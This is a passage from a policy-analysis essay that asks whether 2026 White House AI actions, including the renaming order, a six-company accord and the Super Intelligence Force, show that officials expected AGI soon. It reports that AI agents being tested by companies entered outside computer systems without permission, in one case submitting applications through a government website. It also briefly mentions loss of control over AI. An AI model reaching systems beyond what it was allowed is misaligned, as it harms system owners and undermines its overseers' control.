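Federal sums are small beside what companies spend. After their first-quarter results in 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for the year, much of it on data centers, according to Financial Times figures that Tom's Hardware reported. The Pentagon's entire request for the AI Arsenal, which would cover several years, equals about 6% of that. If the Pentagon spent every dollar allowed under its contracts with the four labs, the total would match roughly ten hours of the companies' planned spending:

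$0.8 billion / $725 billion × 8,760 hours ≈ 9.7 hours

The lack of a federal project to train the most powerful model is weak evidence that officials doubted AGI was near, because a government may expect AGI soon and still leave the cost to industry. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that AI is probably the first revolutionary technology since the railroad to come almost entirely from the private sector. If companies are already building data centers as fast as they can get chips and electricity, extra federal money might mostly push up prices.

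This reply is weaker for work that companies have little reason to pay for, such as catching chip smugglers and testing models independently. Companies also have too little reason to protect their models against foreign intelligence services, because a theft would do much of its harm to the country rather than to them. Officials who relied on industry to build AGI would have had even more reason to spend public money on these tasks.

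Some of that money may be in classified budgets. In its public summary for 2027, the Department of War requested $20.5 billion for cyber operations and security, including the defense of critical infrastructure and military suppliers, but it did not single out AI labs. It also requested $2.4 billion for a program called "AI-Enabled Deterrence," whose details are secret. Congress provided at most $245 million for export controls and model testing combined in fiscal 2026, about one dollar for every $3,000 that the four companies planned to invest that year. Congress approved less for BIS than Trump had requested, so that sum is better evidence of what lawmakers were willing to fund than of what anyone in the White House believed.

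## The White House turn to "super intelligence" in 2026

In August 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, wrote that predictions of a rapid takeoff had failed. Fourteen months later the White House had a task force on advanced AI, a safety agreement with six companies and an AI dialogue with Beijing. A change of president or governing party can't explain the shift, since both had stayed the same.

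Several other developments, though, could each have altered policy without altering anyone's forecast of AGI. Sacks gave up his post in March 2026, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian summary of a Politico story. Jay Clayton, who now coordinates AI policy, became director of national intelligence only that August. AI models had become much better at hacking, AI agents had entered outside computer systems without permission, and congressional elections were due in November.

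### From the June order to the task force

The shift had begun by June 2, when Trump signed an order telling agencies to protect government systems against AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on AI security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order presents AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Trump also asked for government access to advanced models before their release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that he asked for a month of access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

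Officials who thought the United States was in a close race to AGI might have favored the shorter period so that a finished model would not have to wait three months. Fear of what a new model could do would instead have led officials to want longer to examine it. Companies eager to release their products would also have wanted the cut, so lobbying explains it at least as well as belief in a close race does.

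In September Trump met Xi Jinping, and on September 25 Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In the most dangerous of Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds, the United States might seek an agreement with Beijing to slow development, and talks like these could lead to one. But the September announcement covered only emergencies and further discussion. If one country's AI agents broke into the other's banks, both governments would want an emergency channel whether or not AGI was close.

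Four days later Trump hosted technology executives at the White House, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. They agreed to work with independent auditors to assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. They also promised to try to keep their tools from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The same day, he signed the order renaming AI.

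On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) quotes its stated purpose as ensuring "that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Clayton chairs the task force. His three deputies are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President Vance is also a member, and Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice advise it from outside. The task force has 120 days to report, though Wiles can extend its work.

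### A word that agencies have to use

In the renaming order, which Hindustan Times published in full, Trump wrote that AI systems "increasingly represent not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". The order's third section keeps the existing legal definition of AI, so the new term applies to spam filters as well as to GPT-6 Astra. Its use therefore doesn't necessarily reflect a belief that AI is already close to surpassing people.

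Trump also told agencies to avoid acknowledging the old term where possible, and they followed the instruction literally. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the Marine Corps told its personnel in October that rules on security, privacy and purchasing would not change with the name. The Navy asked for "Super Intelligence" concepts for arranging the systems inside a new attack submarine.

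The Pentagon's main AI office became the Super Intelligence Office on November 13. Cameron Stanley, who leads the department's AI work, said the office's mission was to use "sovereign Super Intelligence to ensure decisive military superiority across every domain". The department said that its existing programs and partnerships would continue without interruption. After the order, Stanley would have used the term whatever he expected, so the word is now almost no evidence that the Pentagon expects a decisive breakthrough. A historian could reasonably have read the same sentence as a sign of that expectation in 2025. A count of federal documents that mention superintelligence would jump in October 2026 even if no official had changed a forecast.

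Trump's choice of "super intelligence" could still reflect his own expectations for AI. He told reporters that the technology was "bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. But he also objected to the word "artificial", complaining that "artificial intelligence" sounded like "fake news". Hindustan Times describes the change as an attempt to improve the image of an unpopular technology. That explanation fits his complaint better than reading the new name as a forecast, and he did not say when AI would gain any new ability.

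The order could still lead to a narrower meaning for the term. In it, Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to propose a legal definition reflecting the capabilities the order describes. A definition limited to systems that outperform people at most kinds of mental work would show that officials thought such systems needed their own law, though they might only be preparing for the possibility that such systems will be built.

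### Dating the possible causes

The table sets the main events that may have influenced the White House beside its decisions.

| Date in 2026 | Possible influence | White House decision |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 | | Order on AI and cybersecurity |
| July to September | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose incidents involving their AI agents | |
| September 1 | OpenAI places GPT-6 Astra in its "Critical" category for cyber risk | |
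| September 12 | Dario Amodei calls for the industry to pace its development of frontier AI | |
| September 25 | | AI dialogue with China |
| September 29 | | Accord with six companies and renaming order |
| October 4 | | Super Intelligence Force |
| November 3 | Congressional elections | |

The best explanation for the June order is the growing ability of models to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The order dealt with cybersecurity, and Trump signed it before the companies disclosed the summer's incidents. By then, the White House wanted to see advanced models before their public release. Accounts that begin with the September lunch therefore make the change look more sudden than it was.

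The incidents explain the later decisions better. In several cases, AI agents that companies were testing entered outside systems without permission. The companies' promise in the accord about unintended access addresses this problem almost exactly. According to MeriTalk (2026), Clayton cited one of the incidents when he explained why the task force was considering mandatory reporting. In that incident, Anthropic's agents had submitted incomplete applications through a government website. Clayton was speaking within weeks of the decisions, and his explanation is more credible because it matches the accord's terms.

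Someone who expects AGI soon could see the same incidents as an early warning, because agents that evade today's restrictions might be much harder to stop once they are more capable. The incidents could have influenced policy by changing officials' forecasts, but showing this would require evidence that an official drew this conclusion at the time. Clayton talked about repairing the affected systems and preventing a repeat.

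If belief in near-term AGI influenced the accord, it most plausibly did so through appeals from the heads of AI companies. Amodei, who expects extremely powerful AI very soon, used his September essay to call for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Within three weeks, Washington had announced talks with China, and the companies had accepted outside auditors.

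However, the accord did not slow anyone down. Trump blamed "negative forces" for raising such concerns and had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax". If the idea of using auditors came from Amodei's proposal, his expectations helped shape an accord brokered by a president who rejected his warning. But the idea of outside audits is much older than his essay, and establishing where the accord's drafters got it would require drafts of the accord.

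The companies seem to have been less involved in the task force itself. N1 reports that four industry representatives told Politico the White House had not broadly informed the industry before Trump announced the task force. This counts against a coordinated lobbying campaign, though it doesn't rule out a private request from one company.

Public opinion and the approaching elections could explain why Trump made several announcements in ten days. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* describes widespread opposition to data centers and alarm about job losses. A voluntary accord and a study due three months after the vote let him respond without imposing new rules on companies. The renaming fits this motive even better, because it took almost no effort and changed only how AI sounded.

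Electoral pressure explains the content of the task force's work less well. Trump reaffirmed his support for building data centers quickly in the same week as the accord, although most voters in the Quinnipiac poll opposed having them built near their homes. The task force also left effects on jobs to the Labor Department and assigned its own committees other subjects. A White House guided mainly by voters' complaints would probably have put jobs and electricity bills first.

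### What the charter and Clayton's statements are about

The task force's charter, which Politico obtained, lists subjects including financial services, energy, transportation, agriculture and emergency services, with special attention to biological threats and the water supply. The task force must also report on civil liberties, cybersecurity, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. According to Hindustan Times, the task force will consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards.

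None of these subjects depends on AGI. An AI system could help someone attack a water company without matching a person at nearly all mental work. N1 reports that Anthropic had already found scientists in foreign countries using its models to research dangerous pathogens. "Standards for advanced models" could include plans for AGI, but the phrase applies equally to models already on sale.

At its first meeting, on October 15, the task force agreed to address cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The last item is the closest to a concern about AGI, since many people who expect AGI fear that humans will lose control of it. But a company can also briefly lose control of a much weaker system, as happened that summer. Clayton's examples involved weaker systems of this kind. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI products that hack websites.

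His approach to regulation also suggests that he was thinking about present harms. Clayton, a corporate lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020, has pointed to risk management there and at the Federal Reserve as models for AI. He also told CNBC that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Penalties and lawsuits work when a harm is limited enough for someone to repair or pay for afterwards, so they would be little use against a superintelligent system that had permanently escaped control.

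But Clayton may just be using the methods he knows. Someone worried about AGI would also want companies to report incidents early, because small failures might reveal how a more capable system would behave. His interest in reporting is therefore compatible with a belief that AGI is near, even though the incidents of 2026 were enough to justify it.

One of Clayton's remarks sounds more like a belief in a race to AGI. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that he told the Wall Street Journal, "The risk of not being first is high." Being first matters most if the winner gains a permanent lead, as some people expect from AGI. But intelligence chiefs usually want their country to be first in important technologies, and Clayton did not say what the country had to reach first or by when. He also said the government should stay informed without "holding people back", a position Trump's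 advisers had taken while dismissing near-term AGI.

Vance is the member most likely to have raised arguments about imminent AGI, since he has read *AI 2027*. But his membership is weak evidence that those arguments had any effect, because vice presidents sit on many government bodies.

### The work so far

At its October meeting, the task force set up three committees. Michael leads the one that handles incidents and how companies report them, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson the one on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, also lead a group to implement the accord. The task force asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for a report on risks, and Clayton said Sacks would lead a risk study, which is probably the same project.

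Putting Sacks in charge of this work fits poorly with the idea that the White House had come to believe in near-term AGI, since an administration that now expected a rapid takeoff would have had reason to choose someone else. Sacks may have changed his mind after a year of fast progress, but the appointment also makes sense if officials wanted a study of current risks from someone who would not recommend heavy regulation.

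The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting, according to the White House. Two days later, Clayton said that the government was "requiring" AI companies to address harms, and he was considering mandatory incident reports. The companies' existing commitments were voluntary, so his remark may have hinted at tougher policy or just been loosely worded. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the task force had no lasting strategy backed by Congress.

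The Justice Department separately created its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum dated October 13 and announced on November 5. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's purpose as coordinating cases against foreign governments, criminal groups and companies that misuse AI. The task force will also advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation" and take over the work of an AI task force the department announced in January. The memorandum predates the election, so the November announcement is poor evidence that interest in advanced AI outlasted the campaign.

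The 120-day deadline itself reveals little about anyone's timeline. Take the invented forecast used earlier for the chip factories, with a 50% chance of AGI in each three-year period. The chance that AGI would arrive during the study is:

1 − 0.5^(120/1,095) ≈ 0.07

An official who believed this forecast might accept a 7% risk to get better recommendations, especially if the government could take urgent steps in the meantime. Those steps would be better evidence of urgency than the deadline. The main ones so far concern reporting and coordination.

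### What the February report could reveal

The task force's report is due in early February 2027, or slightly later if the 120 days began with its first meeting. Its value as evidence that officials expect AGI within about five years will depend heavily on what it contains.

| Possible content | Value as evidence |
|---|---|
| Frequent use of "Super Intelligence" | Almost none, because agencies have to use the term |
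| Incident reports, audits and protection against biological threats | Little, because current models justify all three |
| Publicly funded protection of model weights against foreign spies | Some, though current models are also worth stealing |
| Limits on AI systems that help to build their successors | Some, and more if the reason given is a rapid increase in capability |
| A power to stop training runs, or a proposed agreement with Beijing on the pace of development | Considerable, because either would conflict with Trump's stated policy |
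| A recommendation that depends on a forecast of AGI by a particular date | Strong, especially if earlier drafts contain the same reasoning |

A forecast that changed a recommendation would be stronger evidence that belief in near-term AGI drove policy than a forecast in an appendix. The report might, for example, estimate a 30% chance of AGI by 2030 but propose only incident reporting. Officials would then have taken AGI seriously without believing it was imminent, and current risks alone could justify their proposal. If they instead proposed an expensive security program for completion by 2028 because they thought AGI would probably arrive in 2029, the forecast would explain both the cost and the deadline.

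A clear reversal by Sacks would also be informative. Predicting AGI within a few years would contradict his public doubts, so he would have little reason to do it unless the evidence had persuaded him. The same forecast from an AI company would be less surprising and more likely to serve the company's interests.

If the public report doesn't mention AGI, that will be only modest evidence that those who wrote it doubt AGI is near. Trump has called AI warnings a hoax, and his appointees may not want to contradict him in print. Clayton, as head of the intelligence agencies, could also put sensitive forecasts in a classified annex. The recommendations Trump adopts, and the money he requests for them, would then be easier to interpret than the omission.
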